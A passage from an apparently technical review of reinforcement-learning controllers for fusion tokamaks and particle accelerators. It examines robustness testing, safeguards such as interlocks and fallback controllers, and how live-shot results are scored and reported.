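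These results support a claim about a tested range of targets, and they are unusually easy to interpret because they include the failures. They show what happens when operators request a different plasma, but give much less evidence about what happens when the plasma or the machine behaves differently from expected. The two overlap somewhat, because a plasma 20 cm lower in the vessel is closer to some coils and further from others, so it also responds differently. Even so, the figures don't show how the controller would handle a 30% error in resistance or an extra delay in the power supplies. Tracey and colleagues also ran a policy trained for this sequence on TCV, but they do not say whether it was the one that produced these results.

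Xing and colleagues tested their vertical-position policy for EXL-50U on several simulated plasmas. They trained it on a model of shot 17567 and describe no randomisation of that model. They then added an integral term, which helps to remove a lasting offset, and ran this version unchanged on models of shots 16235, 16911, 17287 and 17567. In each test, it had to raise the plasma by 50 millimetres, hold it there and bring it back, all within 250 milliseconds.

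The policy brought the position error below 5 millimetres within 10 to 19 milliseconds on all four models, and then followed the rise and fall. The peak error ranged from 6 millimetres on shot 16911 to 48 millimetres on shot 17567, which was used for training. Most of the peak error probably comes from where the plasma started. On shot 16235, for instance, four of the five controllers tested had nearly the same peak error, between 36.8 and 37.9 millimetres.

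This tests one policy under different plasma conditions, but only on three models that the policy had not trained on, each a single example of past operation. The results give little indication of what will happen if the next shot has a faster vertical instability than any of the three. Xing and colleagues leave a careful treatment of growth rate, delay and voltage limits to later work. They also call the controller in their live runs "RL" without making clear whether it included the integral term.

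Every controller compared on a given shot received the same sequence of random noise, so none benefited from an easier one. But with only one sequence per shot, we can't tell how much the results would change with different noise. Running the same 50 sequences on each model would have kept the comparison fair and shown this variation.

There is a more serious question about the PID controller that Xing and colleagues used as a baseline. When they describe the controller that operates the real machine, they give an integral time of 0.4 milliseconds. In the comparison with the policy it is 5 milliseconds, and there is an additional filter on the derivative term. The proportional gain is 2,000 in both places. Since the integral gain is the proportional gain divided by the integral time,

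$$K_i=\frac{K_p}{T_i},$$

it drops from 5 million to 400,000, making the integral action 12.5 times weaker. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, the policy's simulated competitor was not the PID controller used in operation.

On shot 16235, the policy with the integral term had less than half the PID controller's time-weighted error, while the policy without it had about twice as much. It is hard to say how the PID controller would have done with its operational settings. Stronger integral action removes a lasting error faster, but it can also make a delayed loop oscillate, and the comparison included a delay of 1 millisecond. Xing and colleagues may have weakened the integral action for that reason, but they give no explanation. This uncertainty weakens the claim that the policy compares well with operational PID control in simulation, but it does not affect the four-model test of the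 policy, which does not depend on the PID settings.

### How two harmless changes can combine

The published sweeps of targets changed one thing at a time. This makes the results easy to read, but it can miss failures that only appear when two conditions change together. A small example shows how. Suppose a plasma's vertical displacement $x$ grows at a rate of 100 per second without control, and a controller pushes back in proportion to the displacement it measured a time $T$ earlier:

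$$\frac{dx}{dt}=100\,x(t)-K\,x(t-T).$$

Here $K$ is the overall strength of the correction. It depends on the controller's settings and on how strongly the plasma responds to the coils, so it can differ between the simulator and the machine. In the normal case, let $K=250$ per second and $T=1$ millisecond.

With no delay, any $K$ above 100 keeps the plasma stable. With a delay, the correction arrives late, and if it arrives late enough it starts to reinforce the motion that it should oppose. To find the limit, look for an oscillation $x=e^{i\omega t}$ that neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting it into the equation gives

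$$100=K\cos(\omega T),\qquad \omega=K\sin(\omega T).$$

Squaring and adding these gives $\omega=\sqrt{K^2-100^2}$, and the longest delay that the loop can tolerate is therefore

$$T_{\max}=\frac{\arccos(100/K)}{\sqrt{K^2-100^2}}.$$

For $K=250$ this is about 5.06 milliseconds, and for $K=300$ it is about 4.35 milliseconds.

Suppose an engineer tests two changes separately. Raising $K$ by 20%, to 300, is safe with the usual delay of 1 millisecond, which is well below the limit of 4.35 milliseconds for that $K$. Raising the delay to 5 milliseconds while keeping $K$ at 250 is also safe, though only just. With both changes together, the delay exceeds the 4.35-millisecond limit, and the plasma oscillates about 41 times a second, with the swings growing roughly tenfold every 100 milliseconds.

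Varying $K$ and the delay separately can make the loop look more robust than it is when both change. At the normal delay, $K$ could rise to about six times its usual value before the loop became unstable, and at the normal $K$, the delay could be five times as long. But when the delay is 5 milliseconds, $K$ can rise by only about 1.5%, so a 20% increase that looks safe from the separate margins would make the loop unstable.

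This model is much simpler than a tokamak controlled by a neural network, and its numbers do not describe any of the real machines. However, delay and strength of response commonly interact in feedback systems, and they may well do so with these policies. The TCV training did not directly vary the power-supply delay or the strength of the coils, although varying the plasma's pressure and current profile would have somewhat changed how the plasma responded to the coils.

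### Combinations, changes during a run and worst cases

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. With ten uncertain quantities and five values of each, changing one quantity at a time takes 41 runs, while a full grid takes nearly 10 million. Random sampling is a reasonable compromise. If a controller fails under 1% of the conditions in a distribution, 300 independent draws from it have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure, regardless of the number of uncertain quantities.

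This would have been practical for TCV. Tracey and colleagues report that during training their simulator needed about five hours on one processor core for a one-second discharge, and that they ran 1,000 copies at once. The same hardware could have tested a finished policy on 300 random combinations of resistance, pressure, delay and noise in an afternoon, and probably faster, since they found that the simulator runs more slowly in training than in simple tests. They recommend testing a policy on new targets in simulation before an experiment because it takes few resources.

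None of the six studies reports a joint sweep of this kind over the physical properties of the plasma or beam. The tests at CERN combined random errors in phase and voltage, but those are the settings the policies were meant to correct. The four EXL-50U models differed from each other in many ways at once, as real shots do, but four examples are too few to map where control fails. The simulation study of EAST by Adishchev and colleagues comes closest to a large joint sweep, but it varied what the operators ask for, as the TCV tests did.

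Most of the randomisation also assumes that conditions stay the same during a run. A simulated TCV plasma kept the same resistance and normalised pressure throughout the run. In the DIII-D training, the temperature either fell steadily or stayed constant, so the policy never practised with heating that suddenly switches on partway through. Such changes matter because a feedback loop that is stable at every fixed value of a quantity can become unstable if that quantity changes quickly enough. Tracey and colleagues suggest varying the plasma's properties more realistically to improve performance on the machine. The EXL-50U models do change during the run, but only as the recorded discharge did. A harder test would apply the same changes faster, or while the policy was already correcting a large displacement.

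Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures. If they occupy only 0.01% of the conditions, it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting one. An alternative is to search for the conditions in a chosen set $S$ that give the policy its lowest reward. If $R(\theta,\rho)$ is the total reward in an episode under conditions $\rho$, with the network's weights $\theta$ held fixed, the search looks for

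$$\min_{\rho\in S} R(\theta,\rho),$$

by starting from the worst results so far and trying small changes that make them worse. In the delay example, such a search could start from the barely stable case with a 5-millisecond delay and find the failure by raising $K$ slightly. It would work with the simulators that these groups already have, and it needs no access to the inside of the network. None of the six studies reports one for a finished policy, including those from 2025 and 2026.

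If a search finds a failure, engineers can check whether the condition that caused it is realistic, retrain the policy, or keep the machine away from that condition. Finding no failure is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one. The search would still be a harder test than any these policies are reported to have passed in simulation before controlling a real machine.

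## Safeguards before and during live runs

The simulated tests could not rule out a failure on the real machine, so engineers also needed ways to limit the harm a failing policy could do. These safeguards can make the controller look better than it is, especially if nobody records when they acted.

### Checking that the network answers in time

TCV's control system runs a cycle every 100 microseconds. Signal processing and logging take up half of that, so the policy has 50 microseconds to turn the latest measurements into coil voltages. A late output adds delay to the feedback loop, so the slowest output time matters more than the average. A one-second run has 10,000 cycles, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a late output would mean about one late output per run.

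Degrave and colleagues designed the policy around this limit. It has about 266,000 parameters, few enough to fit in the processor's fast cache memory. A network nearly three times as large helped train the policy but never ran on the tokamak. The team compiled the policy and its table of targets into machine code, leaving out everything needed only for training, such as the calculation of random exploratory actions. They checked the timing of every compiled policy with an automated benchmark before using it.

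The timing test is probably the best-founded of the safeguards, because a network of this kind performs the same operations whatever its inputs. Its speed on ordinary measurements is therefore good evidence of its speed on unusual ones, whereas results from a test of control quality don't carry over in the same way. A network that responds on time can still send the wrong voltage, and the paper doesn't report the number of benchmark cycles or the slowest response time.

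Timing is easier on DIII-D, where the policy has 250 microseconds per cycle and only about 38,000 weights. It is much harder in some accelerator control loops. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* describes a system that controls sideways oscillations of the beam at KARA, an accelerator in Karlsruhe. Ordinary machine-learning software is poorly suited to this task because it is mostly designed to process a lot of data per second, rather than to answer each request within microseconds.

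### Handover and command limits

In the first demonstration on TCV, the conventional controller handed control to the learned policy 87.2 milliseconds into the discharge. The plasma had formed by then, so the policy did not have to handle the start-up phase, for which it had no training. The plasma also had low elongation at that point, which made it easier to keep stable. Each simulated training run had started from a reconstruction of the plasma state at the handover time in an earlier experiment.

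If control passes to the learned policy at a preset time and the plasma has formed late or off-centre, the policy may start from a state unlike any in its training. A safer rule would be to hand over only if the plasma current, position and coil currents are within the range of the training states, and otherwise to leave the conventional controller in charge. Degrave and colleagues do not describe such a check.

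After the handover, limits on the commands help protect the coils and power supplies. On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues scaled the network's output to cap its commands at 180 volts in either direction. On DIII-D, the policy's output can range from −10 to +10, which spans the full voltage of the power supplies. Neither limit protects the plasma much, because a full-strength command in the wrong direction is still within bounds.

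Other limits on TCV, such as the maximum coil currents, depended on penalties in training. TCV presumably has its own protection for coils and power supplies, but the paper describes no monitor that would have taken control from the policy during a live run. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers are "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". They say a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption should have a protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock (which blocks or stops operation when a reading crosses a limit).

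### How the policy fits into DIII-D's control system

DIII-D normally uses two magnetic control loops. The shape loop runs at 4 kHz. It reconstructs the plasma boundary, compares it with the target, and uses PID controllers to command 18 shaping coils. The vertical loop runs at 20 kHz and estimates the plasma's height directly from a few magnetic signals. The control system adds the two sets of commands and sends them to the power supplies.

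Subbotin and colleagues built a module that lets the policy override the standard algorithm in the middle of a discharge. The standard system can create the plasma and run another group's experiment before the policy takes over for the end of the discharge. This protects the other group's data but does less to protect the machine, since a late disruption can be as violent as an early one if the plasma current is still high.

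The policy can replace both standard loops, but operators can also leave the vertical loop running beside it. In the first test, the policy was in command for half a second while the vertical loop helped hold the plasma in place. In the next shot, operators extended the policy's time in command to three seconds and switched the vertical loop off partway through. Starting with both was sensible because the vertical loop acts five times for each command from the policy, so it can catch a fast drift that the policy misses. For the same reason, a steady plasma with both running is evidence about the combination, not the policy alone.

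DIII-D also needs a check before the shot that the policy matches the wiring of the shaping coils. Operators can rewire these coils at a patch panel, changing which ones are active and the direction of their currents. Subbotin and colleagues trained each policy for one patch-panel arrangement, so loading the wrong policy could send current through the wrong coils. They do not say whether the software would refuse a mismatched policy.

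They also do not describe a monitor that would return control to the standard algorithm if the policy began to fail. They propose triggering machine protection outside the training range, but this would require monitoring the plasma's temperature and impurity content, and they note that control systems rarely have access to such quantities in real time. The monitor would therefore need new measurements or a reliable way to estimate the missing quantities.

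### Takeover windows

A takeover window limits how long a failing policy can do harm, because the standard controller resumes control at a set time. In EXL-50U shot 20177, the policy had control from 550 to 750 milliseconds. The plasma current began to fall at about 650 milliseconds and tracking worsened, but the policy kept control for the remaining 100 milliseconds because the window could not end early.

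The plasma moved a long way vertically after the window ended. Xing and colleagues exclude this motion from their claims about the policy, which is reasonable as a definition of what they tested. However, the state in which the policy left the plasma may have contributed to the motion, as it may have to the disruptions on HL-3.

Short windows also give a policy little time to fail. A policy that lost the plasma at random, on average once per second of control, would still complete about 90% of 100-millisecond windows. Short windows are therefore a good safeguard for a first trial, but success in them is weak evidence about longer runs.

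### Limits and interlocks on accelerators

Operators can make many accelerators safe by quickly switching off the beam, a safeguard that tokamaks lack. Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, explain that a stray high-power beam can damage equipment unless sensors along the beam line detect it and the machine aborts the beam quickly. Tokamak operators can't make the machine safe by cutting the control voltages, because an elongated plasma would then drift into the wall.

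At COSY, Awal and colleagues limited the magnet currents to 70% of their maximum in either direction and changes to 15% per step. If the 15% refers to the maximum current, the policy could still cross the whole permitted range in ten steps, or about a minute. The step limit prevents sudden jumps and gives operators time to react, but it doesn't keep the policy away from bad settings inside the range. Awal and colleagues also rewarded the policy for keeping the beam intact, because in earlier experiments it had sometimes reached the requested position and width by losing some or most of the beam. The paper describes no interlock on beam loss.

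The PSI cyclotron had much more elaborate protection. Haj Tahar and colleagues trained the controller at low beam current and used manual scans to choose limits for the main magnet and one accelerating cavity that left some margin from the interlock thresholds. They supplemented the machine's standard interlocks with their own, which tripped if a beam-timing reading became invalid, beam losses exceeded a threshold, or the extracted current moved more than 20% from its nominal value.

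When an interlock tripped, the software returned to the last valid settings, with a small random change to avoid repeating the same problem. If the beam did not recover within the allowed time, the software stopped the policy and put the system into a safe mode until the extracted current had been stable for at least 40 seconds. During training, the policy also received a large negative reward for every trip.

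Haj Tahar and colleagues report the interlocks for each training run. Each run used a different cyclotron setup, which changed how many times the particles circled before leaving.

| Turns in the cyclotron | Interlocks during the training run | Interlocks after the policy had converged |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 |

Only 7 of the 88 interlocks occurred after the policy had converged and was solving every episode in ten steps or fewer. Human operators caused 13 interlocks while changing between the five setups, although they also tuned the machine at much higher beam current. No interlock tripped during three overnight runs with the policy frozen, but in the 74-turn setup beam losses rose gradually through the night. Haj Tahar and colleagues retrained the policy for about half an hour the next day to bring the losses down again.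 Interlocks trip only when their thresholds are reached, and performance can worsen a good deal before then.

Later, the researchers tested a policy at higher beam currents, starting each test from randomly disturbed settings. Some of these settings tripped interlocks before the policy could act, so the researchers narrowed the permitted range and reduced the maximum step size. These precautions were sensible, but they probably also made the starting errors smaller. The policy's success at high current is therefore evidence of how it performs within those tighter limits.

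Neither the COSY nor the PSI paper describes an operator approving each command. Operators could probably have intervened at either machine, since each step took six seconds at COSY and about ten at PSI, but PSI's overnight runs were meant to work without them.

### Why quantum devices need less protection

Control pulses reach a superconducting chip at very low power, and the electronics that produce them have a fixed maximum output. A bad pulse may push a qubit into a higher energy level that the computation doesn't use, but the controller can reset the qubit and start again. The most useful safeguard is therefore often a saved set of good pulse settings, which limits the machine time and data lost to a poor policy.

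### Keeping a trusted controller in reserve

A machine that can't just be switched off needs another way to stop a failing policy. In what the computer scientist Lui Sha called the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the machine while a simple monitor checks the machine's state. If the state gets too close to a danger limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers understand well. The advanced controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because safety depends on the monitor and the simpler controller. This works only if the monitor switches early enough and the simpler controller can recover from the state the machine is in when it takes over.

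A small model shows how these two requirements interact. Suppose a plasma's vertical displacement $x$ grows at a rate $\gamma$ without control, and the coils can add a limited push $w$ in either direction:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\gamma x+w,\qquad |w|\le \gamma x_{\max}.$$

Beyond $x_{\max}$ the plasma moves away faster than the coils can push it back, so no controller can recover it. Suppose the monitor trips at a displacement $x_{\text{trip}}$, and the fallback's commands take effect after a delay $\tau$. In the worst case, the faulty policy pushes the plasma outwards at full strength during that delay. Solving the equation for this case shows that the fallback can recover the plasma only if

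$$x_{\text{trip}}<x_{\max}\left(2e^{-\gamma\tau}-1\right).$$

The right-hand side reaches zero when $\tau=\ln 2/\gamma$. With any longer delay, no trip threshold is low enough. This maximum delay is about 4.6 milliseconds for the moderately elongated TCV plasma, which has a growth rate of 150 Hz. At a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, it is only 0.5 milliseconds, or five control cycles. If the delay were 0.3 milliseconds at that higher rate, the monitor would have to trip before the plasma had moved 31% of the way to $x_{\max}$. A real system would have less time, because the model assumes a perfect fallback controller and coils that respond instantly.

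Setting the threshold very low would cause false trips whenever the measurements were noisy. A monitor that predicts trouble could give more warning. Rajput and colleagues review neural networks trained to predict errant beams at the Spallation Neutron Source, an American accelerator, but warn that such networks can become unreliable as the machine drifts away from the conditions in the training data. A learned monitor would therefore need its own evidence of robustness.

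None of the groups working on TCV, DIII-D, HL-3, EXL-50U, COSY or the PSI cyclotron reports deliberately testing whether a monitor trips early enough or a fallback can recover. The PSI work comes closest, because its interlocks tripped many times on the real machine. The software recorded whether each problem required a return to earlier settings or a full stop, but the published totals combine the two, so they don't show how often returning to earlier settings was enough. Most of the interlock signals were also inputs to the policy, so a faulty sensor could in principle have given both false readings. The interlocks also used beam-loss readings from the collimators near the cyclotron's exit, which the policy did not receive, and the machine's standard protection remained in place.

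On tokamaks, the best evidence about whether a fallback can recover the plasma comes from scheduled handovers, such as the returns to PID control that preceded HL-3's disruptions. The standard controller cannot be assumed safe either. In one series of 251 ordinary discharges on EXL-50U, before the policy's live runs, 95 disrupted, and uncontrolled vertical motion accounted for 77% of these. The series included demanding experiments, but a controller that often loses the plasma in normal use may not be able to rescue one that a failing policy has already displaced.

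Engineers could test the fallback in simulation by replacing the policy's commands with bad ones, letting the monitor trip, and recording which starting states the fallback could recover from. They could then repeat a few of the milder cases on the machine, with a low-current plasma that would do little damage if it disrupted.

### Protecting the machine and judging the policy

Evidence about safeguards can help show whether the machine is protected from damage, but not whether the policy is robust. A reliable interlock may prevent all damage even if the policy is poor. If the safeguards miss a condition that the policy handles badly, the policy could cause serious damage there, even if it controls the plasma well in nearly every other condition.

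Suppose a policy would lose control in 10 of 100 runs, and a fallback rescues 9 of them. The whole system's success rate is 99%, but the policy's own success rate is 90%. If a paper reports only how the runs ended, readers can't work out the policy's own rate. A limit that clips extreme commands or a second control loop that corrects drift can hide a policy's failures in the same way, but its effect is less visible.

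To judge the policy separately from its safeguards, a reader needs the commands the policy issued before any clipping, the corrections other loops made, and the time and cause of every intervention. A test of the policy's robustness should count a run as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even if the machine was never in danger. Haj Tahar and colleagues' interlock counts are a good start because they show how often the protection had to act even in training runs that ended well.

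## Results of live tokamak discharges

Only a live discharge includes everything that a simulator leaves out, but it tests a policy only in the conditions that arise. Researchers have reported using learned policies for feedback control of discharges on TCV, HL-3, DIII-D and EXL-50U. Most of these policies regulate the plasma's current, position or shape, but two projects on DIII-D deal with its interior. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to adjust heating and shape to keep a disruptive instability from starting. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker describes policies that learned from archived data and then controlled the plasma's rotation speed at different depths.

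An earlier experiment on KSTAR, a Korean tokamak, used reinforcement learning for feedforward control of plasma pressure, according to Degrave and colleagues. Feedforward commands are fixed before the shot and don't change in response to measurements during it, so the experiment did not test learned feedback control.

| Study | Controlled | Live shots reported | Shots attempted | Length of control | Error | Baseline | Disruptions |
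|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues, TCV, 2022 | Current, position, shape | About one per configuration, plus one repeat | Not reported | About 0.9 s; 0.2 s for two plasmas | 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm in the basic demonstration | None | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, HL-3, 2024 | Current, position, shape | 6 | 13 | 0.1 to 0.4 s | Mostly plotted curves | PID, compared in words | Frequent after handback in the first 3 shots; none in the next 3 |
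| Seo and colleagues, DIII-D, 2024 | Pressure and risk of tearing | 4 described | Not reported | To the planned end of the steady phase in 2 shots | Estimated risk just below its limit in one shot | 2 conventional shots | 2 of the 4 described |
| Subbotin and colleagues, DIII-D, 2025 | Position, shape | 11 scored; total not reported | Not reported | 0.5 s and 3 s in the first two shots | Shape mostly within 1.2 cm; X-point about 4 cm off vertically | None | Not reported |
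| Sonker, DIII-D, 2025 | Rotation | "Initial shots" | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues, EXL-50U, 2026 | Current, position | More than 10; 1 scored | Not reported | 0.65 s in the scored shot | On average 5.9 kA and 0.5 cm in radius | 1 PID shot | Not reported |
| Xing and colleagues, EXL-50U, 2026 | Vertical position | More than 10; 7 scored | Not reported | 0.1 s scored; 0.2 s in one shot | Typically 1 to 5 mm | PID, earlier in the same shots | Not reported |

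Only Wu and colleagues state how many shots they attempted. Seven shots on HL-3 were lost before the handover to the policy. When a paper omits the number of attempts, readers can't distinguish such losses from failures under the policy's control.

### Tracking errors on TCV

In the basic demonstration, the TCV policy took a plasma from rising current to a safe shutdown, in much the same sequence that Tracey and colleagues later used. Between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, the root-mean-square (RMS) errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm.

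The policy was most accurate while the plasma was diverted, with errors of 0.28 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.53 cm in shape. In the first 0.35 seconds of the scored period, the errors were 0.71 kiloamperes and 0.78 cm. These figures imply a shape error of about 0.86 cm over the remaining 0.3 seconds, which include the change to the diverted shape and the ramp-down. The good overall result therefore doesn't come from scoring only a calm part of the shot.

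Degrave and colleagues used the same method to train policies for more difficult plasmas, including ones with negative triangularity and "snowflakes". In a plasma with negative triangularity, the D-shaped cross-section faces the other way. A snowflake has two X-points close together, which spreads the escaping particles over more of the wall.

| TCV plasma | RMS error in current | RMS error in shape | Other RMS error |
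|---|---|---|---|
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm | 0.018 in elongation |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with beam heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm | Not given |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm | 0.070 in triangularity |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm | 3.7 cm in X-point position |

All four plasmas stayed within the targets for current and shape. The policy controlled the snowflake's X-points less accurately, with an average error of 3.7 cm. It brought them from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm apart, so an error of that size would be large by the end, but the average doesn't show when the errors occurred. The policy that held two separate plasmas also raised the current in each, but the main text gives no error for it.

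Each result appears to come from a single discharge. The researchers repeated only the heated-plasma experiment, running it first without heating and then with it, using the same policy and targets. The policy performed similarly in both shots up to the time when heating began in the second. This is encouraging, but two shots show little about how much results vary from day to day.

The shape error also averages over the boundary. Degrave and colleagues place 32 target points around the desired boundary and find the shortest distance $d_i(t)$ from each point to the actual boundary at each time step. Over $T$ time steps, the RMS error is

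$$e_{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{32\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{32}d_i(t)^2}.$$

If the boundary were 4 cm off at one point throughout, twice the 2 cm aim, and exact at the other 31, this formula would give an average error of only 0.71 cm. The paper also plots the boundary against circles of 2 cm radius around the target points, which would reveal such an error, but it does so only for selected times.

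### How researchers know where the boundary was

TCV's sensors don't measure the plasma boundary directly. After a discharge, a code called LIUQE works it out by equilibrium reconstruction. The code looks for a distribution of current within the plasma that satisfies the force balance and best fits the magnetic measurements. If $m_i$ is the reading of sensor $i$, $\hat m_i(p)$ is the reading that a plasma with parameters $p$ would produce, and $\sigma_i$ is the sensor's uncertainty, a typical fit minimises

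$$\chi^2(p)=\sum_i\left(\frac{m_i-\hat m_i(p)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

The published shape error is the distance between the target and this reconstructed boundary, so it doesn't include errors in the reconstruction itself. Degrave and colleagues say that the reconstruction typically agrees with the boundary seen by cameras to within 1 cm. If we treat this 1 cm as an independent RMS error, the error in the basic demonstration rises from 0.75 cm to $\sqrt{0.75^2+1^2}=1.25$ cm, and the error for the highly elongated plasma rises from 1.6 cm to 1.9 cm. The first is well within the 2 cm aim, and the second is only just within it.

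The two errors may not be independent, because the policy reads many of the same sensors as the reconstruction. The problem is easiest to see on EXL-50U, where Guo and colleagues estimate the plasma's height in real time from just four magnetic probes:

$$Z=\frac{B_{\mathrm{LU}}+B_{\mathrm{RU}}-B_{\mathrm{LL}}-B_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_Z I_p}.$$

The subscripts give each probe's position (left or right, upper or lower), $I_p$ is the plasma current and $C_Z$ is a calibration constant. If the upper-left probe reads too high by $\varepsilon$, the estimated height is too high by $\varepsilon/(C_Z I_p)$. A controller using this estimate would hold the plasma too low by the same amount, and a score based on the same estimate would show no error. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether their published position errors come from this estimate or from a separate reconstruction.

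TCV is less vulnerable to a single bad sensor because its policy reads 72 magnetic probes and flux loops. One faulty value will usually disagree with the rest, so someone checking the fit can find it. If the policy relied heavily on that sensor, the reconstruction might reveal the mistake. A calibration error common to many sensors is more dangerous because it can distort both the policy's actions and the reconstruction without making the fit look poor. LIUQE, the reconstruction code, also supplied the starting states for training, so a consistent bias in it could affect both how the policy learned and how the researchers scored it.

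Camera images also show the two separate plasmas and the legs of the diverted plasma, so these features can't be artefacts of the magnetic sensors. The paper does not report a boundary error measured from the images for the runs controlled by the policy.

### Holding a fixed shape on DIII-D

A test of an RL24 policy on DIII-D lasted three seconds, three times as long as the policy's longest training episodes. The plasma's centre stayed on target throughout, even after operators switched off the fast vertical loop, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to higher plasma pressure and to the policy's commands, which lowered the total coil current by 15%.

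Most of the published accuracy figures are for the later RL25 policies and cover the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 shots with the same target shape. With one of these policies, the average distance between the boundary and its target was below 1.2 cm in most cases. The plasma's centre was typically about 0.25 cm off horizontally and 0.5 cm vertically. The X-point was off by 0.4 cm horizontally and 4 cm vertically. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a later conference paper by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, says that the vertical errors "reached up to 4 cm", so it's unclear whether 4 cm is a typical value or the worst one.

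According to the conference paper, both RL25 policies ran on a single experimental day, so all 11 shots probably had nearly the same wall conditions and sensor calibration. The shots are good evidence that the result repeats within a day, but much weaker evidence that it would repeat in the next campaign.

Subbotin and colleagues chose the last 100 milliseconds to avoid transient effects, so the figures show how accurately the plasma settled, but not how far it moved after the handover or during events earlier in the run. The researchers also say that the boundary stayed within 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, and they illustrate this with plots over time, including some in which the heating power changed. They don't compare these results with those of DIII-D's standard controller on the same target, so it is unclear whether 1.2 cm is better or worse than usual.

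Each DIII-D policy was trained to hold one shape, starting from a plasma already close to it. The journal version of the study, which Xing and colleagues cite, is accordingly titled *Demonstration of reconstruction-free static magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2026). The preprint's title did not include the word "static". The TCV policies followed targets that changed during the shot, so the two sets of results support different claims even where the errors in centimetres are similar.

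### Comparisons with PID control on EXL-50U

Both EXL-50U studies compare a policy with the machine's usual PID control. Guo and colleagues used two discharges, 12204 under the policy and 12165 under PID control, with similar targets for current and position. They scored both discharges over the period from 500 to 800 milliseconds.

The policy held the plasma's radial position more accurately than PID control, with an RMS error of about 0.7 cm compared with 1.7 cm, but it held the current less accurately, with an RMS error of 9.4 kiloamperes compared with 7.3 and a largest deviation of 32 kiloamperes compared with 19. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy prioritizes radial position, but their explanation isn't very convincing. Their reward gives the two equal weight, and near the target it falls about five times as fast with a given percentage error in current as with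 the same percentage error in radius.

The paper's radial figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, the policy reduced the mean squared error by 41%, but the values given there correspond to RMS errors of 3.9 cm for PID control and 3.0 cm for the policy. These exceed the maximum deviations in the results table, 2.8 and 1.7 cm respectively. An RMS error can never exceed the maximum, so the text's values must be wrong or come from a different period. The mean squared errors in the table are consistent with its other figures and imply a reduction of about 83%.

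With only one discharge for each controller, any other difference between the discharges could also explain the result. For example, wall conditions or impurities might have made one plasma easier to control.

Xing and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing the two controllers within the same discharge. In each of seven shots, they scored PID control from 450 to 550 milliseconds and the policy from 550 to 650 milliseconds. Both controllers therefore worked with the same sensors and nearly the same plasma. The average position error was mostly between 1 and 5 millimetres for both, and the policy used a lower RMS coil voltage in all seven shots.

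The pairing removes differences between shots, but PID control always came first. Let $c$ be the true difference in coil voltage between the policy and PID control, and let $d$ be the change that would have happened between the two windows anyway, for instance because the plasma was becoming steadier. The measured difference is then

$$\Delta_{\text{PID first}}=c+d,$$

and more shots in the same order can't separate the two terms. If the policy went first in some shots, the second window minus the first would instead be

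$$\Delta_{\text{policy first}}=-c+d,$$

and half the difference between the two results would give $c$. This assumes that the first controller doesn't leave the plasma in a state that makes the second one's job easier or harder. The order may have worked against the policy in one respect, since its window included the moment of takeover, while PID control had already been running.

An easier check, requiring no new experiments, would be to estimate $d$ by scoring ordinary discharges run entirely under PID control over the same two windows. If the PID voltage usually falls between the first window and the second, some of the policy's apparent advantage comes from timing. Xing and colleagues don't report such a check.

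The seven plasmas also seem to have been fairly easy to control. EXL-50U's PID controller can typically hold plasmas that rest against the wall to within millimetres, but diverted plasmas commonly oscillate vertically by about 5 cm. A smooth oscillation of 5 cm from top to bottom has an average error of about 16 mm, several times the PID error in most of the scored windows. The comparison therefore shows that the policy could match PID control where PID was already working well, but not whether it would do better in the oscillating plasmas that motivated the project.

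The voltages alone are not enough to show whether the lower voltage is an advantage. It is if it reduces wear or leaves more in reserve for a large disturbance. But it could also mean that the policy responds more weakly, which might be a disadvantage if the plasma became more unstable.

### Which shots and windows count

Xing and colleagues scored seven shots, which they call "representative" of more than ten takeovers, but they don't explain how they chose the seven. They say control was stable in all the takeovers, so the unscored shots may have been less suitable for comparison. The score for shot 20177 stops at 650 milliseconds, which excludes the later period of worse tracking. Guo and colleagues also ran more than ten discharges but give numerical errors for only one. That discharge was not among their tests of diverted plasmas, which the policy could not fully sustain.

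Leaving out failed takeovers can change an average far more than leaving out ordinary shots. Suppose a policy takes control of the plasma in 20 shots. In 18 of them, it keeps the plasma an average of 3 millimetres from its target. In the other two, the average error is 100 millimetres because the plasma drifts into the wall. The average error is 3 millimetres over the successful shots and 12.7 millimetres over all 20. Either average is less useful than reporting that the policy kept control in 18 of 20 shots, with an average error of 3 millimetres in those 18.

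Averaging the error over only the successful shots can make a worse policy look more accurate. If a policy loses all the difficult plasmas, its average covers only the easy ones, while a better policy's average also includes difficult plasmas that it held less precisely. A fair comparison requires either reporting the number of takeovers along with the error or averaging the error over the same shots for both policies.

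The scoring window should depend on the claim. The last 100 milliseconds are suitable for measuring settled accuracy, while the whole period of control better shows whether the plasma ever came close to the wall. Researchers can honestly use either window, but their choice is more convincing if they make it before seeing the data. None of the TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U papers reports choosing its scored windows in advance.

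### Preventing tearing instabilities on DIII-D

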